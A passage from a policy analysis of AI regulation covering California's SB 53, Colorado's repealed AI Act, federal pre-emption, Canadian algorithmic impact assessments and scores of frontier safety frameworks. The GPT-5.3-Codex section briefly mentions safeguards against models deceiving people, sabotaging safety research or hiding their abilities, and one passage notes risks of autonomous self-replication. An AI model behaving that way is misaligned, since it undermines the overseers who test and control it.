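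No frontier developer appears to have argued publicly that SB 53 does not apply to it. In the nearest case, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI took for granted that the promise was binding.

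This is only weak evidence that coverage is settled. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and a company that had decided it was outside the law would have no reason to announce it.

### What a developer can still decide

SB 53 does not require a company to publish how much computing power it used. The total includes the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but an outsider who estimated only the original run would place the model below it. The statute also does not specify whether to count computing power used to generate artificial training data, so two honest developers could reach different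 totals.

For a company like Google, this uncertainty hardly affects whether the law applies, because training one frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. But it can affect which models need a report. A covered company that trains a new model with 9 × 10^25 operations can release it without a transparency report, even if it is as capable as an older model that needed one.

A developer that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold will not file New York's disclosure statement or the EU's notification, so those regulators may not know that it is covered either. California's ban on false statements would not necessarily help, because it applies to statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework, and the developer may have made none.

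A developer has more freedom over updates. Under SB 53, it must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but the law does not define that phrase. A large frontier developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

The wording of that test can determine whether a series of small improvements ever triggers a new report. Suppose a framework counts an update as substantial if the model scores at least 10 per cent higher than the previous version on tests of dangerous capabilities. The company then releases twelve monthly updates, each scoring 5 per cent higher than the last. The final version scores about 80 per cent higher than the original, yet no update required a new report. If the framework instead compared each update with the last version that had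 a report, the second update would have required a new one.

This is self-classification of the kind New York allows employers, but it is an improvement because the framework is public, so readers can see the test and criticise it. An applicant in New York never learns how much weight an employer gave a score. Readers still can't check whether the company applied the test correctly, though, unless it publishes the results for each update.

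The revenue threshold leaves less room for dispute, because accountants measure revenue routinely. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls or that share its owner. A laboratory with $50 million in sales is therefore a large frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model and is controlled by a conglomerate with $20 billion in revenue. SB 53 does not define control, so disputes are more likely when a big investor owns a minority stake and has unusual rights over the company.

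Because a developer's status depends on the previous year's revenue, a company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Until then it would owe only the basic transparency report and incident reports. A well-funded laboratory with hardly any revenue would also owe only these reports.

A capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations poses a different problem, because its developer is exempt without having to interpret anything. When it passed SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

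SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how well people other than the developer can verify whether a company or model is covered. Local Law 144 would have been much easier to study if its drafters had aimed for coverage that outsiders could verify. But the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to change the thresholds.

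### How Colorado came to drop its assessments

Covering many organisations creates a political problem as well as a practical one, because each one has a reason to object. The annual assessments in Colorado's 2024 Act would have applied to deployers that used AI in decisions about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) and later reports show how the Act came to an end:

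- On 17 May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed the Act, which was to take effect on 1 February 2026.
- In August 2025, the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026.
- On 9 April 2026, xAI, the company that makes the Grok model, asked a federal court to block it. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later.
- Later in April, the court ordered the state's attorney general not to begin enforcement until 14 days after it had ruled on xAI's coming request for an injunction.
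- On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The April order granted a pause that the attorney general and xAI had requested jointly, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). No court decided whether the Act was constitutional.

Polis criticised the Act when he signed it, saying it created a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, and he later formed a working group to revise it. Businesses also pushed hard for changes. *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), written for employers by the law firm Proskauer, illustrates their complaint. It lists the "onerous" requirements employers faced, including impact assessments, risk management programmes, annual reviews and disclosures about discrimination.

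The legislature passed the replacement by an overwhelming majority, after attempts to amend the Act had failed in two sessions in 2025. Some supporters may have wanted to relieve local employers, while others may have wanted to end a lawsuit or avoid a fight with Washington.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the impact assessments, the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes and the reports to the attorney general among the removed requirements. It also points out that many industries likely to use automated decisions are exempt from what remains.

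Most of the legal attack targeted duties other than the assessments. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the rules on discrimination would force it to retrain or constrain Grok to suit Colorado's views on fairness. The Justice Department argued that the Act compelled companies to discriminate by race and sex. xAI also objected to compulsory disclosures, but it sued as a developer, and the Act required the annual assessments from deployers.

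The assessments were therefore part of the burden businesses complained about, but only a small part of the constitutional case. Colorado removed them together with several other duties, so we can't tell from the repeal whether a law that required assessments and little else would have survived. The legislature dropped the document in which a deployer had to analyse its own system, but kept several that pass on information. Under SB 26-189, developers must give deployers technical documentation, and deployers must explain an adverse decision to the person affected within 30 days. Both must keep compliance records for three years.

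Local Law 144 also covers a great many employers, and it is still in force. One reason may be that employers can often decide that their own tools are exempt, so those that dislike the audit have less reason to campaign for repeal. This is a guess, since there are only two laws to compare. If it is right, legislators who write a broad duty have to choose between one that organisations can easily escape and one that they will fight.

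### Fewer companies to object

Rules for frontier developers mostly avoid the pressure that comes from burdening thousands of businesses. SB 53 imposes no duties on a hospital or bank that merely uses AI. Its numerical thresholds also make it harder to argue, as xAI did in Colorado, that nobody can tell what the law covers.

Some frontier developers support disclosure. In Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes Palo Alto, says that both the large developers and safety advocates back disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. OpenAI has called on California to strengthen SB 53. But the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations said in July 2025 that they opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Two software and technology trade groups later supported a federal draft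 with similar duties, but it would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop models.

A short list of covered companies doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. Utah's HB 286 used the same two thresholds as SB 53 and would have burdened hardly any Utah businesses. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. It also would have required child protection plans for some chatbots and let whistleblowers sue, so the frontier documents may not have been the main objection.

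A law that covers only a few companies can still face a constitutional challenge, because it takes only one company with the money and the will to sue. xAI challenged Colorado's Act, and it is separately challenging a California law on training data.

### Pre-emption by Congress

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, threatens the frontier duties more than the cost of compliance does. The Trump administration has pursued it since late 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome. In July the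 Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's.

None of these measures is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law on their own. The administration can still sue, support other plaintiffs and lobby state legislators, as it did in Colorado and Utah. Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

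The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would leave state rules for deployers in place, so state requirements for frontier developers' safety frameworks would be more exposed to pre-emption than those for employers' impact assessments.

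The result would still be very different from Colorado's repeal. The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. States would lose control of the documents, but developers would have to write similar ones under federal law.

Trahan proposed a weaker form of pre-emption on 19 November. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would override less protective state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California could not keep its 15-day one. A state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another would be harder to judge, and Trahan has not released the full text.

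The midterm elections improved the prospects for this version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. Democrats have too few seats to do either alone, so the final wording will probably depend on some Republicans and perhaps on the president.

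### Challenges under the First Amendment

Limiting a law to a few companies does little to protect it from a claim that it compels speech, because that claim depends mainly on what the companies must say. xAI is making that claim against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

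The outcome for other AI laws depends on how strictly the court reviews AB 2013. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California asks for a more lenient one. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' concern that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, although opponents of the suit think xAI will probably lose. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

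A ruling on climate disclosure may matter more for SB 53. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that California probably cannot make companies report their climate-related financial risks. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the court objected to forcing companies to make predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgements. The court let the state require figures for companies' own emissions and for the energy they buy, because these are facts connected to their business. The decision was preliminary and did not concern AI.

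If a court applied the same distinction to SB 53, California could still require developers to disclose a model's release date and supported languages. The required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments would be more vulnerable to challenge, because they contain predictions about rare events. California could reply that developers only have to summarise assessments they have already made, under frameworks they wrote themselves, and that the state does not tell them what to conclude. That reply would be weaker if California adopted the baseline standards that Newsom's administration recommended in November and required developers to assess their models against them.

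## How a required assessment becomes a formality

An organisation can accept that a law covers it and still write the required document without learning anything about its system. This is box-ticking, which satisfies the form of the duty but changes no decision. Even a conscientious manager may do it if the duty is loose and the launch date is close.

### Why box-ticking happens

Suppose the manager of a benefits office has spent eighteen months and most of her budget on software that flags claims for investigation. The software is due to start in March. In February she learns that she must first write an assessment of the "foreseeable risks" to claimants and the safeguards against them. Four features of her situation make a perfunctory document likely:

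- **The duty is open-ended.** She could discuss foreseeable risks in one paragraph or commission a six-month study, and either might satisfy the law.
- **She owns the project.** Any serious problem she writes down could delay a launch on which her reputation depends.
- **She can complete the template without new testing.** If it only requires her to state whether a process for detecting bias exists, she can answer from the project file.
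- **No decision depends on the answer.** The software starts in March whatever she writes.

Changing one of these features would change what she is likely to write. If an error rate above 5 per cent for any group of claimants postponed the launch, she would have to measure it, but she would also have a strong reason to choose a method that makes it look low.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar pattern in American employment law. Civil rights statutes banned discrimination but left its meaning vague, and enforcement was weak. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that these often did little to change how employers treated people, yet judges came to accept them as evidence of compliance. If her account also holds for documentation duties, organisations will produce the visible signs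 of compliance whether or not their conduct changes, and regulators and courts will gradually adopt the industry's own idea of an adequate document.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power makes the related argument that auditors tend to check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, because control systems leave records. Power describes two ways this can go wrong. The paperwork can become disconnected from the work, so that nobody on the benefits project reads the assessment. It can also reshape the work, so that the team measures only what earns credit on the form.

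Andrew Selbst, a law professor, applied this kind of reasoning to algorithms in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He distinguishes two purposes of an assessment: to make a company consider harm early, and to give regulators documentation that helps them learn to write better rules. Regulators depend on the company's knowledge and cooperation, so he expects companies to shape the assessment to avoid liability and make money, which makes the first purpose hard to achieve in the short term. But regulators can still learn from incomplete or mediocre documents, so in his view an assessment could be worth requiring even if it changed nothing about the project.

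### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment should be less vulnerable to box-ticking than the benefits manager's assessment. The government wrote the questions and fixed the points, and the resulting score determines which safeguards a department must adopt. In the 2024 version of its directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set these requirements, among others:

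| Impact level | Share of possible risk points | Outside experts consulted | Public notice | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Can be automated | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Plain-language notice | Can be automated | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | Notice and published documentation | A human makes it | Deputy head of the department |
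| IV | 76–100% | At least two | Notice and published documentation | A human makes it | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes peer review as compulsory for systems at Levels II to IV. Level I systems don't need it. At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

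A completed assessment from the employment insurance programme illustrates the scoring. Officers recalculate a claimant's benefit when new information arrives, and since 2013 about 300,000 of these recalculations have come in each year. The department built a machine-learning model that predicts whether a recalculation will raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the cases with no predicted change and concentrate on the others. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* record these points:

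| Part of the form | Answers that scored points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Service would not be timely or efficient without the system | 2 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2); reversible effects (1); brief effects (1); "little to no impact" in five areas, including rights, health and economic interests (1 each) | 9 |
| Data | Uses personal information (4), in decisions about the same people (2); has several data sources (4); connects to other IT systems (4); security class, control and collection of the data (4) | 18 |
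| **Total** | | **30** |

The 2024 version of the tool had a maximum of 126 risk points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The system's score of 30 was 23.8 per cent of that maximum, which put it in Level I. The department earned 29 of the 46 mitigation points, or 63 per cent. A deduction required 80 per cent, so the risk score stayed at 30.

Rating the effects one point higher in three of the five areas would have raised the score to 26.2 per cent and moved the system to Level II, which requires an outside review and a public notice. Most of the system's points came from facts about the data that an outsider with access could check. But the five ratings of how the system affects people were judgements made by the department that wanted the system.

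The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether it has an audit trail earns no credit for one. It is not cautious for risk questions, because a department that never investigated an effect gets the same lowest score as one that investigated and found nothing. Further investigation can therefore only raise the risk score or leave it unchanged.

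Some of the official instructions could help keep the assessment from becoming a formality. Departments should complete it once during design and again before production, and they should be ready to provide documents as evidence on request. These steps give departments a chance to correct an early guess if someone requests the evidence.

### What departments wrote

The department answered six questions in the employment insurance assessment with the same paragraph, word for word. The paragraph explains that the model will reduce a backlog and let officers concentrate on important cases. That is a reasonable answer to the question about public benefits. But the department also gave it as the reason for expecting little or no impact on claimants' rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, none of which the paragraph addresses.

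The answer about economic interests is more informative. It gives the model's accuracy in identifying claims with no change as 90 per cent, and describes the worst case as closing the file of someone owed a higher benefit. If the figure means that 90 per cent of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged, closing 100,000 of them would leave about 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them underpaid. If it means that the model finds 90 per cent of all unchanged claims, it does not show how many underpaid people the model misses. The department still rated the economic impact as little to none.

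The department did plan safeguards. Staff check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will stay the same, and officers recalculate any claim that a client asks about. The assessment also discloses that the department consulted nobody outside the federal government and that the system can't produce reasons for its recommendations. Critics can use these admissions, so the form had some value. But one assessment isn't enough to establish how often departments paste in their answers.

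Mehta and colleagues also criticised a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that analyses employee reviews. They found that it used yes-or-no questions with no room for elaboration and contained little about why the tool might do harm. Again relying on a single form, they concluded that the process "may well function primarily as a bureaucratic rubber stamp".

Requiring written answers instead of ticked boxes would not necessarily fix this. Mehta and colleagues contrast the Canadian form with China's algorithm filing system, which requires companies to discuss their design choices in short written answers. When two Carnegie Endowment researchers examined the partly public filing for the social network Weibo's "hot search" feature, they found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents.

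*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares another assessment with the experiences of the people affected. Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some applicants. The system never refuses anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on each application. In its assessment, the department rated the system Level II overall but rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions invited a long explanation. The department described audit trails, logs and bias tests, but repeatedly noted that many of these materials were not public.

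Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Only about 5 per cent were in groups of posts specifically about visitor visas. In these, applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them and how long they would have to wait. One wrote that the processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Others had job offers that would expire or hoped a parent could arrive before a baby was born.

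These posts don't show that the system caused the delays, and it may have shortened the wait for simple applications. People who post on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical applicants. But the posts do show that waiting can seriously harm applicants. The department had justified its low rating partly by saying that the system automates only favourable findings. That addresses wrongful refusal, but someone whose application goes into a slower queue can still lose a job.

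Canada's AI Register is an inventory, not an assessment, but departments also complete it in a standard format. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the 409 systems in the register were for internal use. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Entries rarely explained how staff learned to interpret the outputs, and many did not mention any risk of error, even for systems that classify or summarise. Das and colleagues warn that such registers could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". Their study examined only what departments had written, so it can't show whether departments trained their staff or tested for errors without recording it.

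### Where assessments made a difference

The visa system's Level II rating led to a review by outside experts, which the employment insurance system avoided by about three points. According to Das and colleagues, the National Research Council's review supplied technical details that the assessment lacked. It identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and explained how the department had trained and checked it. The reviewers suggested experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The review covered the modelling and paid little attention to how officers made decisions, but the department had to defend a design choice to somebody outside the project.

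Published assessments can also help people they were not written for. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, World Privacy Forum researchers interviewed a Canadian immigration lawyer who uses the assessments to understand how the immigration agency's algorithms affect decisions about his clients. The assessments are useful to him even if they changed nothing inside the agency.

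Selbst's hope that regulators will learn also has some support. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that in June 2025 it added more detailed questions to the tool and more space to explain impacts and mitigations. Since the 2024 version, the tool has gone from 51 to 65 risk questions and from 34 to 41 mitigation questions. The government says feedback from experts inside and outside government led to the accompanying changes to the directive, but it doesn't say that officials learned from the completed forms.

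Johnson and Heidari's classroom experiment suggests that completing a template can change how people think. After the exercise, half of the 38 students changed which value they considered most urgent for their product, for example from fairness to safety. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Some raised harms that no student had listed beforehand, including job losses, and more students proposed specific remedies than before.

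The students had no product to launch, no budget to protect and no fear of a lawsuit, so the experiment tested the templates without the incentives that encourage box-ticking. It also lacked a comparison group that discussed the product without a template, and conversation alone may have caused some of the change. Still, the results are some evidence that questionnaires can be useful. They are also consistent with the idea that the situation of the person filling in the form matters more than the form itself.

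An assessment succeeds most clearly when it stops a harmful project, but such cases are hard to count. Canadian departments have to publish only the final assessment, so if a department abandons a project after a worrying first draft, there may be no public record of it. GDPR assessments can stay private altogether. Public records therefore probably understate, by an unknown amount, how often assessments change or stop projects.

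### What privacy professionals report

The GDPR leaves organisations more freedom than Canada's questionnaire does. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) compares practice before and after the law took effect. It found that manuals and templates were useful mainly for demonstrating compliance, and less so for thinking about data protection or putting it into practice. It was often unclear which team should run an assessment, and the required staff training on data protection tended to be weak. The study also credits the GDPR with raising awareness of data protection worldwide.

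Organisations found it easier to judge how bad a harm would be than how likely it was. Likelihood is even harder for frontier developers to judge, because catastrophes are much rarer than data breaches.

*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) draws on interviews with privacy professionals. They reported little adherence to established methods and felt that assessments neglected the interests of the people whose data an organisation used. Some thought organisations could combine privacy assessments with newer assessments of fundamental rights, but there was concern about "assessment fatigue". According to the study, solid evidence on the benefits of privacy assessments is scarce.

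The professionals have some credibility because they are criticising work that they or their colleagues do. But interviews record impressions, so they can't establish what share of assessments are formalities or whether the neglected people suffered as a result.

### How much safety frameworks commit companies to

Safety frameworks leave the companies that write them even more freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the commitments in frameworks that twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

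The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 per cent if it addressed the criterion moderately well, and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers produced the first scores and two others reviewed them.

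Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. The ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
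| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Developers often blame vague commitments on how young the science of AI risk is. That may explain the low ceiling in risk analysis, but it doesn't explain the results in governance well, where the ceiling is highest and most companies are far below it. A company can make an executive responsible for risk, or give internal auditors a role, without a scientific breakthrough.

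The researchers acknowledge limits in their method. Their criteria come from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this one, and they describe the benchmark as aspirational. They measured whether a commitment existed, not its quality, so a company could score well on thresholds and still set them too high. Scoring also required judgement. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

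Above all, the scores measure written commitments, not conduct. A careful company that writes little down would score badly, and a company can break a promise that earned it points. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's features and test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The frameworks also began as voluntary documents, and the assessment of Anthropic used a version from May 2025 that the company has since replaced. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how companies write when SB 53 can penalise them for breaking their commitments.

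A median of 18 per cent means that outsiders could hold companies to rather little, though it doesn't mean that most frameworks are formalities. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A developer with such a framework can find a serious risk, carry on, and remain within its commitments. This discretion allows much the same outcome as in the benefits office, where the software started in March whatever the assessment contained.

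All twelve frameworks also scored poorly, between 0 and 10 per cent, on processes for discovering new kinds of risk. Cohere's framework excludes the danger of AI systems acting autonomously or replicating themselves because the company considers research into it methodologically immature. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate the risk further rather than leave it out. Canada's rule about unknown answers has a similar effect because it gives an unstudied risk the lowest score.

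### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, was about what the company's Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The model was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity, meaning OpenAI thought it capable enough to facilitate significant cyber harm.

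The framework requires special safeguards for models in that category, meant to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, alleged that the company had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Its clarification of the "ambiguous" wording, in the model's safety report, was that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The two readings differ in one situation:

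| OpenAI's finding about the model | Safeguards on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | Required | Required |
| High cyber risk without long-range autonomy | Required | Not required |

The disagreement matters more because no one can reliably measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test. It relied on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

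OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. Its reading may still be right, since a requirement that applies only to models with a dangerous combination of abilities could make good sense. But without evidence that only OpenAI had, a reader could not check the claim of compliance and would have to accept OpenAI's judgement at each step.

California's attorney general could have settled the question with a public finding. The office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its later suit over the Hugging Face breach relies mainly on other laws, so the court may never rule on what the Preparedness Framework required in February.

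Under a traditional rule of contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 doesn't tell courts to read safety frameworks that way. Developers would have a reason to write clearly if courts did, but they would benefit from ambiguity if courts accepted any plausible reading they offered. Edelman's work on employers suggests that courts may gradually come to accept the company's interpretation.

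The law may also favour vague promises over specific ones. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without a particular safeguard. The first company wrote "We will install this safeguard before release" in its framework, and the second wrote "We may install this safeguard where appropriate". The first company has broken its framework and could face a fine of up to $1 million. The second has probably complied, although it did the same thing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a related point when he called the floor set by SB 53 low, since a company basically has to choose its own plan and be honest about it.

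Still, the dispute compares well with New York's experience with bias audits. The Midas Project could make a specific allegation because OpenAI had published a rule, placed the model in a category and released a report that outsiders could compare with the rule. OpenAI then had to explain itself in public. A job applicant who finds no bias audit on an employer's website usually can't make a specific allegation or get a public explanation.

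### Specialist staff and release thresholds

Defenders of safety frameworks can argue that frontier developers, unlike the manager of a benefits office, employ people whose job is to test models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks can also link the test results to the decision to release a model, whereas a deployer often completes its form after making the important choices.

Specialist staff remove one cause of box-ticking. A company that runs its own evaluations can produce new evidence about its model, while the employment insurance assessment consisted largely of answers that officials already had. But expertise doesn't make the company commit to acting on that evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon have plenty of experts, yet their frameworks scored 20, 18 and 18 per cent. A specialist can also help a company find a defensible reason why a safeguard doesn't apply.

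A threshold that controls release could matter more. In the model of good practice that Stelling and colleagues use, a company specifies in advance what level of safeguards it needs if a model reaches a certain level of danger. If the safeguards fall short, the company stops development or deployment until they reach that level. Such a document isn't a formality if the company follows it, because the test result determines what the company must do next. Canada's tool has a version of this, since a higher score brings outside review and, at Level III, a human decision.

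The advantage depends on who controls the measurement. When crossing a threshold brings burdensome requirements, people who want the project to go ahead have more reason to keep its score below the threshold. Canadian departments can't change the thresholds, but they rate the impact of their own systems. A researcher could look for signs of pressure by plotting all published Canadian scores and checking for a cluster just below 25 per cent. A single score in that range, such as the employment insurance system's 23.8 per cent, doesn't prove that there was pressure.

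Frontier developers both set the thresholds and run the tests, and they release too few models for anyone to look for such a cluster. Outsiders have to judge each case separately. For GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the need for safeguards depended on OpenAI's proxies for autonomy. A release threshold makes a framework matter more than a form that nobody acts on, but it also gives the company a larger stake in how its staff interpret an uncertain result.

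That pressure is easier to resist if someone outside the product team has the authority to delay a release. Most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined don't identify such a person. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic's framework described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several companies may have such people without mentioning them, but a specialist who finds a dangerous result needs to know who can act on it, and so does a regulator who later asks why the model was released.

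## Safety frameworks that developers can rewrite

A regulator who asks why a company released a model also has to establish which version of the company's safety framework applied at the time. The standards for deployers are more stable because deployers can't change them themselves. An employer whose hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women can fix the tool, replace it, or keep it and risk a lawsuit, but it can't amend discrimination law to make 0.75 acceptable. Canada's Treasury Board revises its questionnaire, but the new version applies to every department, and no department can time the change to suit its own project.

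California holds large frontier developers mainly to their own promises. Under SB 53, it can fine one that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (*Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). Suppose a framework bars the release of any model that lets novices complete twice as many steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a new model lets them complete three times as many. The company could add safeguards or delay the release, but it could also raise the threshold to four times, because nothing in SB 53 forbids a revision that weakens a commitment. The EU leaves less room for this because it separately requires developers to mitigate systemic risks.

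### Duties when a framework changes

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to publish.

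The 30 days also let a company act on a change before publishing it. In the example, the company could raise its threshold on 1 June, release the model on 8 June and publish the new threshold on 1 July. The statute doesn't specify whether the version still on the company's website binds it until then. A false justification might breach the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, but an accurate but incomplete one would be harder to challenge.

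The EU's Code of Practice sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 and requires more detail. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to list every commitment it has altered. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how much this omission matters.

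### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had issued at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, such as "we may consult outside experts."

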